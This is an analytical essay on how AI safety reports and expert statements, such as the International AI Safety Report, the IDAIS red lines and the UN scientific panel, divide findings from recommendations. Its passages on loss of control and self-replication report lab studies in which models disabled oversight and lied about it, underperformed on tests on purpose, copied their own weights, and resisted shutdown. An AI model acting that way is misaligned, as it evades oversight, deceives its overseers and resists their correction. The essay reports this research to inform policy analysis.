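# Descriptive and Prescriptive Consensus in AI Safety Assessments

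## What it means to agree on evidence and to agree on action

Since 2023, groups of scientists have published joint documents on AI safety. Some only review research, while others call on governments and AI developers to act. Most deal with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and the harm it could do through misuse or loss of human control. The same people often work on both kinds of document. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs a United Nations scientific panel on AI, and has signed several of the calls for action.

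Both kinds of document address the risk of self-replication, in which an AI system copies its code and its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) to other computers, where the people who ran it may no longer be able to switch it off. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) stated that "current models cannot reliably complete key steps required for self-replication". Its example was the identity check a model would have to pass to rent cloud computers. Two years earlier, Chinese and Western scientists had met in Beijing as part of a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The statement they agreed on, the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (IDAIS, 2024), says that no AI system should be "able to copy or improve itself" unless humans explicitly approve and help.

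A researcher who signs the first sentence commits herself to a belief about models at one moment, and a test could prove her wrong next month. Bengio and colleagues, drawing on research from before December 2025, noted that the time over which AI agents can work alone had doubled every seven months on average since 2019. By July 2026, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) was citing a study that put the doubling time for certain software tasks at four to seven months. The belief may therefore soon be out of date. Signing does not commit her to thinking that self-replication would be bad or that anybody should prevent it, so a colleague who finds loss of control implausible can also sign, as can one who fears human extinction.

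Someone who signs the Beijing sentence need not believe that any existing AI system can copy itself, but must hold that no system should have that ability without human approval. The sentence sets a red line, which is a capability or behaviour that an AI system must not have or show, whatever the benefit. The two sentences are compatible, so Bengio could chair work on one text and sign the other without contradicting himself.

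Bengio and colleagues describe a laboratory study in which a model, given the opportunity, copied what it had been told were its own code and weights to new servers. Whether that model is "able to" copy itself in the Beijing sense depends on whether one success in a staged test counts, or only reliable success outside the laboratory. The finding does not settle how to read the rule, and the Beijing signatories left the point open.

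### The premise that evidence does not supply

Descriptive consensus is agreement among experts on what the evidence shows, including what is unknown or disputed. Prescriptive consensus is agreement among experts that someone should do something. To get from the first to the second, one needs a judgement of value. The argument for the Beijing red line might run like this:

1. AI systems cannot yet replicate reliably, but the relevant abilities are improving.
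2. Letting an uncontrollable system loose would be worse than giving up whatever a self-copying system could do for us.
3. So no system should have the ability without human approval.

The third line does not follow from the first without the second. A person who gives more weight to the benefits, or who worries more about clumsy regulation, can fully accept the first line and still recommend waiting.

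The same gap appears in what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. A government that acts before it has enough evidence may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting may leave its society exposed. The UN panel describes much the same dilemma. Its mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", informing policy choices without recommending one, so it does not tell governments which risk to accept. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, was under no such restriction. At the launch of the panel's report, he told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026), in effect judging delay to be the worse error.

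People rank these goods differently. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes consultations that received over 1,500 written submissions ahead of an international meeting on AI. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This is weak evidence that their values differ, since the groups may also have disagreed about the facts. Still, a better evidence review seems unlikely to bring the two rankings together by itself.

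Descriptive work involves value judgements about what to examine. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition of the Report to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, leaving out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. That choice directs policymakers' attention even though it doesn't recommend any action.

### Breadth, depth and content

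A claim that experts agree can be about how many of them agree, how strongly they are committed, or what they agree on.

Breadth of agreement is how many people, countries or camps support a text. Agreement on the 2026 Report is very broad. Bengio and colleagues count over 100 contributing experts. The Report also has an Expert Advisory Panel, for which 29 countries and three international organisations (the EU, the OECD and the UN) each chose one member.

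Depth of agreement is how much each backer has committed to, from supporting the process to endorsing every sentence. The Report does much worse on this measure, and openly acknowledges it in a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair, of any individual in the writing or advisory groups, or of the supporting governments. The advisory panel gave "technical feedback only". The press release, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), gives little sign of this and describes the Report as "backed by" that same panel. In their introduction, Bengio and colleagues do attribute one shared belief to the contributors, but it is about process. They say the contributors believe that constructive and transparent scientific discourse on AI is necessary.

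The disclaimer makes sense for an evidence synthesis, which gathers and weighs existing research whether or not its authors agree. The IDAIS meetings are consensus formation, in which experts try to reach a shared view that did not exist before, so a signature has to mean more there. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists about two dozen signatories for Beijing. The statement is a few hundred words long, so presumably each signatory accepted all of it, although it contains no clause to that effect.

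Drafters can choose how deep a consensus goes in both descriptive and prescriptive texts. The 40 members of the UN's scientific panel present their report as a "broad consensus" and do not expect any member to endorse every point. The earlier UN AI Advisory Body, whose job included making recommendations, took nearly the same approach in *Governing AI for Humanity*. Its members claimed a "majority consensus" and also did not expect anyone to endorse every point. The UN's documents therefore do not fit a pattern in which descriptive texts are broad and shallow and prescriptive ones are narrow and deep.

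A descriptive text can accommodate almost any disagreement by reporting it. Bengio and colleagues write that expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control "varies greatly", and both an optimist and a pessimist can accept that sentence because it does not take a side. A call for action is less flexible. If half of its drafters want a ban and half do not, they can leave the ban out or word it loosely enough for both halves to accept, but they cannot report the split and still call for a ban.

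A count of signatures measures only how many people support a statement. Adding the lists together inflates even that number, because Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang all signed in Beijing and served as senior advisers to the 2026 Report. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, has said that a public appeal for red lines represents "a very strong consensus", Communications of the ACM reported. He may be right about how many people want red lines, but the number of signatures doesn't show how many would still sign if the text specified exactly where a line runs.

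### Four marks of guidance

A text gives more guidance the more it narrows the options in a decision. Readers can judge this by checking whether a sentence names an actor, an action, a threshold and a date.

The Beijing sentence on self-replication has two of the four elements, an act and a threshold, though counting the threshold is generous. The act is something to prevent. The threshold is "explicit human approval and assistance", subject to the doubt about "able to". The sentence names no actor, so a developer, a cloud provider and a regulator could each assume that the job belongs to one of the others. It also has no date.

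In the same statement, the signatories ask AI developers and government funders to invest at least one third of their AI research and development budgets in safety. This request has three of the four marks: an actor, an act and a threshold, but no date. An accountant could check the threshold once someone had defined what counts as safety spending. Prescriptive statements can therefore also differ in how much guidance they give, even when they come from the same people at the same meeting.

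The Report's sentence on self-replication scores zero on the four marks, as any purely descriptive sentence must. The score partly reflects a limit of the test, because the marks measure only explicit guidance and a reader can often work out more. For example, a regulator who reads that identity checks currently stop models from renting computers learns something about which checks not to relax.

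A statement can also include a mark without giving it substance. The Beijing signatories want governments to introduce registration "immediately" for AI models and training runs above "certain" thresholds of computing power or capability. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from a later meeting in Venice, addresses states by name. Its signatories want developers to present a safety case, a quantitative argument that the system is safe, before deploying any model whose capabilities exceed "specified thresholds", but they do not say what those thresholds are.

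*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals for international agreements and found that most would regulate any model whose training uses more than a set amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. The proposals differ on the amount. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose $10^{21}$ FLOP, Tolga Bilge $10^{23}$, Robert Trager and colleagues $10^{24}$, and the campaign group PauseAI $10^{25}$. The highest figure is ten thousand times the lowest. All of them could still sign a statement in favour of "a compute threshold", and Trager did sign the Venice statement, which does not specify its thresholds.

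Evidence reviews do not currently settle how likely a model must be to undermine human control before mitigation should be mandatory. Bengio and colleagues list this threshold among their evidence gaps, as something still difficult to determine. Setting it also requires a value judgement, because even a precise probability would not determine how much risk a government should accept.

### The documents from review to appeal

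The main documents fall roughly into this order, with pure evidence review at the top and pure call for action at the bottom.

- The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, came out in January 2025 and February 2026 and makes no specific policy recommendations.
- The UN panel published its Preliminary Report on 1 July 2026, and its next annual report will inform a meeting of governments in May 2027.
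- The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) came out in July 2026, after a meeting in May that Singapore organised to drive investment in AI safety research.
- A paper on managing extreme AI risks, which Bengio and others published in the journal *Science* in May 2024, argues from evidence to policy within a single text.
- The UN AI Advisory Body's final report of September 2024 offers findings too, but its purpose was to recommend how the world should govern AI.
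- IDAIS has issued statements from meetings near Oxford (October 2023), in Beijing (March 2024), in Venice (September 2024) and in Shanghai (July 2025), and since then the London Declaration, on cyberattacks and biological misuse, which Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* describes.
- The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, from September 2025, opens with a short account of the dangers and then appeals to governments.
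- The Center for AI Safety's Statement on AI Risk, from 2023, is a single sentence that asks the world to make the risk of extinction from AI a priority.

The texts are ordered by how much of each is appeal and how much is review, not by how much guidance they give. The last one is all appeal but assigns nobody a particular task. Almost none of them set out possible courses of action and leave the choice to others. In a discussion that Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* summarises, Bengio and Nelson pointed to this missing layer of "policy options", which scientists would provide between evidence and legislation.

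For all of these documents, we can ask whether findings or recommendations produce more agreement, and which give more guidance. Many people would assume, without checking, that experts agree more easily on facts than on action. This is a reasonable assumption, because a recommendation depends on a value judgement as well as a finding, and an opponent can object to either.

Experts may agree on action before they agree on evidence. Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the 2026 Report, told China Daily that the project began when there was "not a lot of consensus" on the technical realities of AI. The scientists in Beijing settled on five red lines at a two-day meeting in March 2024, and almost two years later Bengio and colleagues still reported wide disagreement among experts about how likely loss of control is. The comparison is not fair, because the Beijing scientists were not chosen as a sample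 of the field, but it is reason enough to test the assumption that agreement on evidence comes first.

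## The International AI Safety Report and its rule against recommendations

Governments settled the rule against recommendations before the Report was written, at the Bletchley Park summit on 2 November 2023, the day they announced Bengio as chair. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a statement of about a page, sets out the terms. Bengio and his team were to summarise "the best of existing research", without producing new material, and to say where more research was needed. They were not to make "policy or regulatory recommendations". Twenty-nine countries, including the United States and China, agreed to support this, as did the European Union.

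The statement gives no reason for the rule beyond the hope that the review would inform national and international policy. The governments probably knew they wanted different policies. If the text contained no recommendations, the United States, China and the European Union could all receive it without having to defend their own approaches to regulation.

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, described a more ambitious aim on the same day. He told the summit that the idea came from how governments had set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, "to reach international science consensus" (transcript in UK government, 2023). The written mandate covers synthesizing research but not forming a consensus.

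### How the wording changed between editions

*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), an interim version published in May 2024 with 75 contributors, took the rule further than the mandate required. Bengio and his co-writers wrote that they would not "comment on what policy options are appropriate responses" to the risks. This is stricter than a ban on recommending, since one can comment on a policy's costs and likely effects without favouring it. They also declined to discuss how regulation might change the speed of AI development, which is a factual question. They wrote that policymakers had to choose how to balance opportunities against risks, and how cautious to be about risks that remain ambiguous.

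The first full edition, Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report* (2025), came out on 29 January 2025. The UK government presented it as delivering on the Bletchley mandate. It also agreed with the participating countries to keep providing the secretariat until they found the project a permanent international home. The team published two shorter updates before the next full edition. According to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, the writers explained in an October 2025 opinion piece about the first update that the field was "advancing far too fast" for one report a year.

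In the edition of 3 February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that the Report "does not make specific policy recommendations". The 2023 version of the rule does not include the word "specific". The addition may be only a drafting habit, but it leaves room for general recommendations, and the executive summary has something close to one in the statement that "risks must be effectively managed" to realise the full potential of AI systems. Few people would object to that, but it is a claim about what has to happen, and no amount of evidence about AI models would establish it for a reader who did not care about the benefits.

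The 2026 edition is closer to the mandate in scope than its predecessors were, since the Bletchley statement called for a "narrowly defined scope" limited to frontier AI. But it departs from the mandate by drawing on new research, whereas the governments at Bletchley had asked for a summary of existing research. Bengio's foreword mentions new work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, which supplied scenarios and forecasts of AI progress up to 2030.

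### Who agrees to what

According to Bengio and colleagues' account of the process, just over 30 of the "over 100 experts" write the Report, and most of the others advise on it or review it. Their introduction confusingly counts the Expert Advisory Panel, which gave only technical feedback, as part of a "writing team" of over 100.

Outside specialists see early drafts first. The writers then combine the chapters and send the full draft to the advisory panel, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the 2026 edition. The writers consider the comments and incorporate them "where appropriate". The published procedure gives no government, company or adviser a veto, so the writers can leave a paragraph unchanged even if a nominee tells them it is wrong.

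The writers jointly have full discretion over the text, but drafting a passage on biological weapons does not imply agreement with the passage on jobs. Bengio has "ultimate responsibility" for the whole report, even though the disclaimer covers him too. The disclaimer was blunter in the interim report, which "does not represent the views of the Chair"; the word "necessarily" was added later. Under either wording, his responsibility must be for how the team did the work, because he has not promised to agree with every sentence.

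The governments have committed to even less, and none has promised to accept the Report's findings. At Bletchley they agreed to support the Report's development, and Sunak said every country had committed to nominate experts. Britain took on more than the rest by providing the secretariat through its AI Security Institute.

The nominees differ in how closely they are tied to their governments. In 2024 the panel included Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce and Angela McLean, the British government's chief scientific adviser. Japan nominated Hiroaki Kitano of Sony, and Germany and India each chose someone from a research institution. A comment from Khan might therefore have reflected his government's position in a way that one from Kitano would not.

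These details get lost as one source after another describes the Report's backing. Bengio and colleagues write that countries and organisations "nominated" the panel. The press release describes the Report as "backed by" the panel. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, credits the January 2025 edition with "the endorsement of 30 nations", although he belonged to the writing group and knew the procedure. A TIME newsletter described the 2026 edition as "cosigned by 30 governments and international organizations".

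Only 29 of the 32 nominators in 2026 were countries. "Backed by 30 countries" therefore means roughly that 29 governments each picked one person, who had the chance to comment on a draft, and that each government let its name appear in the list. It does not mean that any government, or even its nominee, accepts a particular finding.

The rule against recommendations does not seem to apply to the forewords that some ministers wrote. Lee Jong-Ho, South Korea's science minister, titled his foreword to the interim report "A critical step forward and a Call to Action on AI Safety". In the 2026 edition, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister for information technology, writes that gaps in evidence and risk management "must be addressed alongside innovation" and calls responsible openness of AI models, fair access to computing power and international cooperation essential. A hurried official who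 starts at the beginning will read these forewords before the statement that the Report makes no specific recommendations.

### One risk, from the evidence to the open question

For each risk, Bengio and colleagues present the evidence, then the gaps in it, and then a passage headed "Challenges for policymakers". Their section on loss of control shows how the rule works in practice. They define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. They argue that this could happen only if the systems had the ability to undermine human control, they tended to use it that way, and people deployed them where they had the opportunity.

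The report's evidence on ability comes mostly from laboratory studies. When researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs", some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would restrict their deployment. Models have also become better at recognising when they are being tested, so both good and bad behaviour in tests are weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

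The International AI Safety Report gives these results little weight. When models showed such behaviour, they typically failed in basic ways or the researchers caught them. Loss of control would require several abilities working together over long periods in the real world, and the report judged, on evidence from before December 2025, that this was beyond current systems.

The evidence on tendency is weaker. The clearest example in the International AI Safety Report is an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin in a game. The coin was always in the same place during training, and when the researchers moved it, the agent still went to the old location. Its designers thought they had taught it to collect the coin, but it had learned to go to that location. A more capable system could go wrong in the same way with worse results, but this is an argument by analogy, and the report does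 not claim that the example proves much about future systems. The report also mentions an early chatbot that told a user it could blackmail and hack him, and adds that it is unclear whether such episodes foreshadow anything more harmful.

Opportunity depends on people. The writers distinguish how critical the surrounding system is (a power grid, say), what the AI system can reach, and what it has permission to do. An AI system with access to cloud computing could create new computing resources for itself, but a customer service chatbot could not. The writers expect competition to push companies to grant more access and permissions than they otherwise would.

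The International AI Safety Report also gives the reasons of experts who doubt that humans will lose control of AI: the systems may never have the necessary abilities, or monitoring may catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report endorses neither their view nor that of those who fear human extinction, and concludes that there is too little evidence to determine whether today's capabilities and tendencies would lead to a loss of control.

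The International AI Safety Report then describes the challenges for policymakers. It says that decisions made today will shape whether future systems pose the risk, including "whether there should be rules regarding the access and permissions" of AI systems in various environments. The section ends with a trade-off in which restricting AI in critical settings may sacrifice some of its benefits, while allowing it widely may increase the risk if the safeguards turn out to be inadequate.

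Turning this into advice would take one more sentence, for example that no AI agent in a power company may open a cloud account without human approval. The passage already includes most of what the advice would need. It explains that permissions matter, that they matter most in critical infrastructure, and what a regulator would lose by being too strict or too lax. It doesn't say how much weight she should give to each loss. The passage still scores very low on the four marks of guidance from the previous section, because the only act it contains is a question. But it is of some use to a regulator, who will know after reading it which question to put to her staff.

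The International AI Safety Report comes close to making a recommendation in two places. The summary of its section on loss of control states that managing the risk "could require substantial advance preparation despite existing uncertainties", and the policy passage opens by saying that policymakers who deal with this danger "must prepare for a risk" without being sure how likely it is, what form it would take or when it might arise. The second statement can be read either as a description of what those policymakers' job involves or as an instruction to prepare. A reader who finds the whole scenario implausible would accept the first reading and reject the second.

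Some readers understandably take the report's findings as recommendations. Its executive summary covers safeguards under the heading "Layering multiple approaches offers more robust risk management", meaning that several imperfect safeguards together stop more failures than one alone. Some press coverage of the launch turned this into a recommendation to stack safety measures, but it is a finding about what works. The report leaves readers to decide whether they want more robust protection. Nearly everyone who opens a report on AI safety does, so the finding sounds like advice to them.

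The rule against recommendations has the most effect on the risks that experts dispute most. For well-documented risks, readers mostly agree that the risk should be reduced, so a list of measures with their track record serves almost the same purpose as a recommendation. Readers disagree about whether preparing for loss of control is worthwhile, so they notice that the report makes no recommendation.

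### Whether the Report forms a consensus or collects one

Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, thinks people misunderstand what kind of document the Report is. He divides the scientific contribution to policy into three tasks: generating evidence, synthesising it, and forming a consensus among experts. He considers the Report the best synthesis available for AI policy. No proper mechanism exists for forming a consensus, but he does not want the Report to take this on, as it already occupies a team of over a hundred people for many months. He would rather have the work hosted by NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, which more than 16,000 people attended in 2024. The Report could then pass on the results.

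One of his own examples, thresholds for regulation, shows the difference between synthesis and forming a consensus. Researchers disagree about whether laws should identify dangerous models by the computing power used to train them. Some favour this if regulators do it well. Others reject it as a poor proxy for risk, and a third group would accept it only alongside more direct measures of risk. A synthesis would report these positions and cite the papers. To form a consensus, one would bring their defenders together, perhaps repeatedly over a year, and see whether they could agree on something none of them had proposed, such as a threshold that combines computing power with test results, or one that applies to companies rather than single models.

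He takes the procedure from the IPCC. IPCC authors meet in working groups several times a year, with time set aside for disagreement, and settle matters by argument rather than by vote. Where they can't agree, they use standard terms for degrees of likelihood and may describe rival interpretations. Governments then edit the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misstates the science. This process commits governments to the summary's wording, and no government has done anything comparable for the AI Safety Report.

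Much in the text supports Bommasani. The Bletchley mandate and the disclaimer both describe a synthesis. The published procedure includes rounds of comment but does not require the experts to agree. In the interim report, Bengio and the other contributors say they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", and they offer a snapshot of "consensus, or lack thereof". They also include a separate page for differing views.

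There is some evidence on the other side. The same contributors hoped the project would move them "closer towards consensus". *2025 AI Safety Report*, a set of university lecture slides by Knott, quotes a similar line from the January 2025 edition, in which the experts hoped to help the international community "move towards greater consensus". Together with Sunak's remark about the IPCC, this suggests that several people involved wanted more from the Report than a literature review. But these hopes are about what readers would do afterwards, whereas Bommasani's claim is about what happens while the experts are writing.

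A better objection is that the writers sometimes declare a consensus themselves. The interim report stated that "most experts agree" that AI could hold fluent conversations and write short computer programs, and that it could not yet do useful household tasks as a robot or reliably avoid false statements. It cited no survey beside these claims. Somebody on the team must have judged what most experts thought, and the others must not have objected, which is a small amount of consensus formation even if nobody planned it. The three conditions for loss of control may be another example. The literature on loss of control is scattered, and team members who disagree about the danger now use the same three conditions to discuss it.

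So Bommasani is right about the procedure but probably a little too strict about the result. Outsiders cannot check this kind of accidental consensus, though. Readers can look up how the IPCC's authors and governments arrived at a sentence, but the AI report's writers publish no record of who accepted "most experts agree" and who merely didn't object. Because of the disclaimer, readers can't assume that all the writers accepted it.

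The Report also benefits from not working like the IPCC. Bommasani acknowledges the criticism that the climate panel's search for agreement has led it to concentrate on expected outcomes and play down extreme ones, which are harder to agree on. AI experts disagree most about extreme outcomes. If every contributor had needed to accept the section on loss of control, the claim about human extinction might well have been cut. It could stay because the writers only had to agree that some experts believe it.

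### The American refusal

The United States was among the countries that agreed to the mandate in 2023, and Khan represented it on the panel in 2024. Bommasani's full citation of the January 2025 edition lists Khan among the authors. In February 2026, TIME reported that the Trump administration had declined to sign off on the new edition. Bengio confirmed this and said the Americans had given feedback on earlier versions before declining to sign the final one.

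The published Report has no page of government signatures, so it is unclear what there was to sign. It does list the countries and organisations with a nominee on the panel. The United States is the only country on the 2024 list that is missing from the 2026 list, and the OECD has joined. In practice, refusing to sign seems to have meant staying off that list.

The Department of Commerce did not respond to a request for comment, and no other public explanation has come to light. The administration may have objected to something in the text, or to international undertakings in general, since in January it had also withdrawn the country from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization. There had been signs of a change in the US attitude a year earlier. At the Paris summit in February 2025, as Bommasani recalls, Vice President J.D. Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity"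 rather than AI safety. Vice President Kamala Harris had wanted to address "the full spectrum of AI risk" at the earlier Bletchley summit.

The two explanations have different implications for the assumption that experts and governments agree more easily on descriptions than on recommendations. If the administration disputed the findings, then a major government can reject a text over its facts alone. If it was withdrawing from international projects, it might have refused any text, and we can learn little from the case about whether descriptions are easier to agree on. Bommasani's contrast between the two vice presidents fits the second explanation better, because the administration changed between 2023 and 2026 while the rule against recommendations stayed in place. But this evidence is circumstantial, and both explanations could be partly true.

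Even so, the refusal counts against a strong version of the assumption, that leaving out advice is enough to secure agreement. The report places almost no demands on governments, so if that version were true, the United States would have had no reason to stay away. A weaker version is still plausible, since 29 other countries, including China and Ukraine, stayed on the list.

A government might also have a reason to avoid a purely descriptive text. At the launch, Bengio told Transformer that AI was advancing much faster than the means of managing its risks, which "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". He followed the rule and named no policy. But an administration that wants to leave AI developers alone gains nothing from having its name beside findings the chair presents this way. It is unknown whether anyone in Washington reasoned like that.

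The refusal also gives the list of countries a little more meaning than the disclaimer suggests. Since a government can decline to appear, the 29 that remained have at least shown that they don't mind being associated with the report, though that is well short of endorsing it.

None of this shows whether American experts agree with the Report. The 2026 writing group includes researchers from Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton served as a senior adviser.

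## The UN scientific panel and the line between describing and recommending

The United States also opposed the UN's scientific panel, before its members had written anything. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, through resolution 79/325, to synthesise and analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting where governments discuss what to do about AI.

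In February 2026 the Assembly voted on the 40 members Guterres had recommended. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 of the 193 member states did not vote. The Republic reported that American allies in Europe and Asia supported the appointments.

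The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid "rather than attempt to regulate or stifle" new technologies. The panel has no power to regulate, so she was presumably worried about what might follow from it. No wording in a scientific report could have met that objection. The vote is slight evidence that the United States refused to back the International AI Safety Report because it disliked international projects rather than because of a particular finding.

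The other reservations were about people and procedure. Ukraine supported the panel but suspected that the expert Russia nominated had a conflict of interest. Britain asked the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion. The members serve in a personal capacity, and two are Americans, despite their government's vote.

### What "broad consensus" commits a member to

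The members wrote their Preliminary Report of 1 July 2026 in about a month and a half, according to Maria Ressa, the Philippine journalist who chairs the panel with Bengio. They call it a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in every point, and they also affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement with the findings" ("unilateral" is probably a slip for "unanimous"). This is a stronger commitment than the contributors to the International AI Safety Report made, since their disclaimer doesn't attribute agreement with the findings to anyone.

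Ressa made a stronger claim at the launch. According to the UN's machine-generated transcript of the briefing, she called the report "the minimum we all agree on" and "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She said that when 40 scientists have to agree, they build toward the centre, and the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation.

But the members would not have needed the disclaimer if they all agreed with everything in the report, so Ressa may have meant the main findings. Readers cannot tell whether all 40 members accept a particular sentence, such as the one about catastrophic outcomes, or whether a few let it pass without agreeing.

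### A phrase from climate science

The phrase "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" comes from the IPCC, which two UN agencies founded in 1988. The IPCC describes its work as "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive". Under its governing principles, authors may discuss the scientific and economic factors that bear on a policy but must stay neutral about whether to adopt it.

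The UN adopted the IPCC's phrase but not its approval procedure. Governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, whereas the AI panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Bengio told reporters that people who had watched the political wrangling over the IPCC's summary had advised the panel to keep science and policy apart. He said that truth and preferences are different kinds of things, and that "when they mix, the truth gets distorted".

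Governments sometimes dispute descriptions as well as advice. In 2014, they removed figures showing greenhouse gas emissions by countries' income group from an IPCC summary. The figures contained no recommendations, but some governments objected to them because the grouping might matter in later negotiations over who should cut emissions and who should pay.

The AI panel avoids this kind of interference, but it also lacks a check. A government that finds a "should" in a draft IPCC summary can demand its removal, whereas at the AI panel only the members can catch a finding that has turned into advice. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, doubts that governments and scientists can be kept wholly apart. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he argues that governments need assessments that take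 account of politics, that scientists need freedom from political influence, and that panels decline when they stop balancing the two.

### Six sentences from the executive summary

The easiest way to see how well the members kept to their rule is to check individual sentences. A sentence can be a finding, outright advice ("governments should do Y"), or conditional advice ("to get X, Y is needed"), which falls between the two. The six sentences below are shortened from the panel's executive summary.

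| Sentence | Kind | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "over a billion people now use conversational AI weekly" | Finding | Anyone with the user figures could check it. |
| In laboratories, AI systems "violate their safety instructions to avoid being shut down" | Finding | Researchers could repeat the experiments. |
| The gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" | Hedged finding | It asserts a possibility, though "catastrophic" already judges the outcome. |
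| "Realizing the full benefits of AI while minimizing its risks requires good governance" | Conditional advice | It names an aim and what the aim needs. |
| "Without these investments, AI risks widening inequality" | Conditional advice | Turned round, it means: to avoid inequality, invest in skills and institutions. |
| Next steps exist, "but each requires sustained investment in Member State capacity" | Conditional advice | The members take it for granted that governments want to close the gaps. |

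The sample makes conditional advice look more common than it is. In four of the executive summary's 59 sentences, the panel says that something is required or necessary for some aim. A looser count, which includes sentences such as the one on inequality, gives seven, or about 12%. Six of those seven are among the 14 sentences of the last part, on governance. None of the 59 sentences is outright advice, and none contains "should" or "must". The members therefore technically followed their rule in the text that most ministers will read, but they relied heavily on conditional advice in the part on governance.

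By writing "if you want X, you need Y", the panel's members can tell a minister something useful without choosing her aims for her. Whether Y is needed for X is a factual question, and a government that does not want X can ignore the statement.

The sentence about good governance shows how the argument can fail. As with the International AI Safety Report's passage on layered safeguards, nearly every reader shares the aim, so the sentence works as an instruction. But a government usually cannot have both the full benefits and the smallest possible risk, because restricting AI to reduce the risks means giving up some of the benefits. If "good governance" means governance that secures the benefits and contains the risks, the sentence is true by definition and rules nothing out.

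The panel does better in the body of the report, where it writes that without independent third-party assessment of the kind medicines and aircraft undergo, "assurance of safety largely depends on developer goodwill". Here the panel names a means of assuring safety, and a reader can dispute the claim, perhaps by arguing that liability law would also keep developers honest. But a government that is happy to rely on goodwill can accept the claim and do nothing.

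Conditional advice also needs evidence that the means works, and the panel has little of it. The members count over 40 types of governance instrument but list their real-world effectiveness among the evidence gaps, because the evidence "remains thin". The evidence for the claims about investment also has a small discrepancy. To show that technology can create new jobs, the members write in the executive summary that "over 60% of jobs in 2018 compared to 1945 are new", but in the body the figure is roughly 60% of employment in the United States, compared with 1940. The discrepancy may be due to 40 people writing the report in six weeks.

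The members did not keep to the rule in the body of the report. On chatbots and children, they write that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems". They describe AI agents, which act with little human oversight, as a step change that "demands action". They say governance "should not only target content moderation" but also address what makes disinformation profitable, and elsewhere they call the move from content moderation to system architecture the "most urgent governance shift required". A researcher could believe every finding in that chapter and still think another shift was more urgent, so this is outright advice. The members also call a UN-based platform for dialogue with AI developers "one promising option", which is a mild endorsement, but one that a UN panel is giving to a UN platform.

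### Under questioning

Reporters at the launch kept asking for recommendations. One from Al Jazeera asked why the panel had not said whether an international body should examine new models before their release. Bengio answered that recommending was not the panel's role. Ressa admitted that this "may sound like a cop-out" but said that it made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila. Bengio added that the panel's work would become politicised if it recommended policies.

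Other answers came closer to recommending action. Asked about urgency, Ressa said there was "urgency to act" and listed independent assessment, AI safety institutes, technical secondments for regulators and incident reporting. Bengio said that no single country in the Global South could manage the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries. When a Reuters reporter concluded that some broader initiative would be needed, Bengio replied, "I didn't say it, but yeah." In the press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), Ressa calls the risks "too high", a judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

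The mandate covers the panel's reports, not everything its chairs say to a journalist, so it would be unfair to treat these remarks as breaches. Bengio said openly that he and Ressa, like many of their colleagues, also take part in policy debates outside the panel. Guterres was more careful to keep his advice to governments separate from the panel's findings. According to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), he told governments not to wait and then left the room, "in full respect for the Panel's independence", before the chairs presented their findings.

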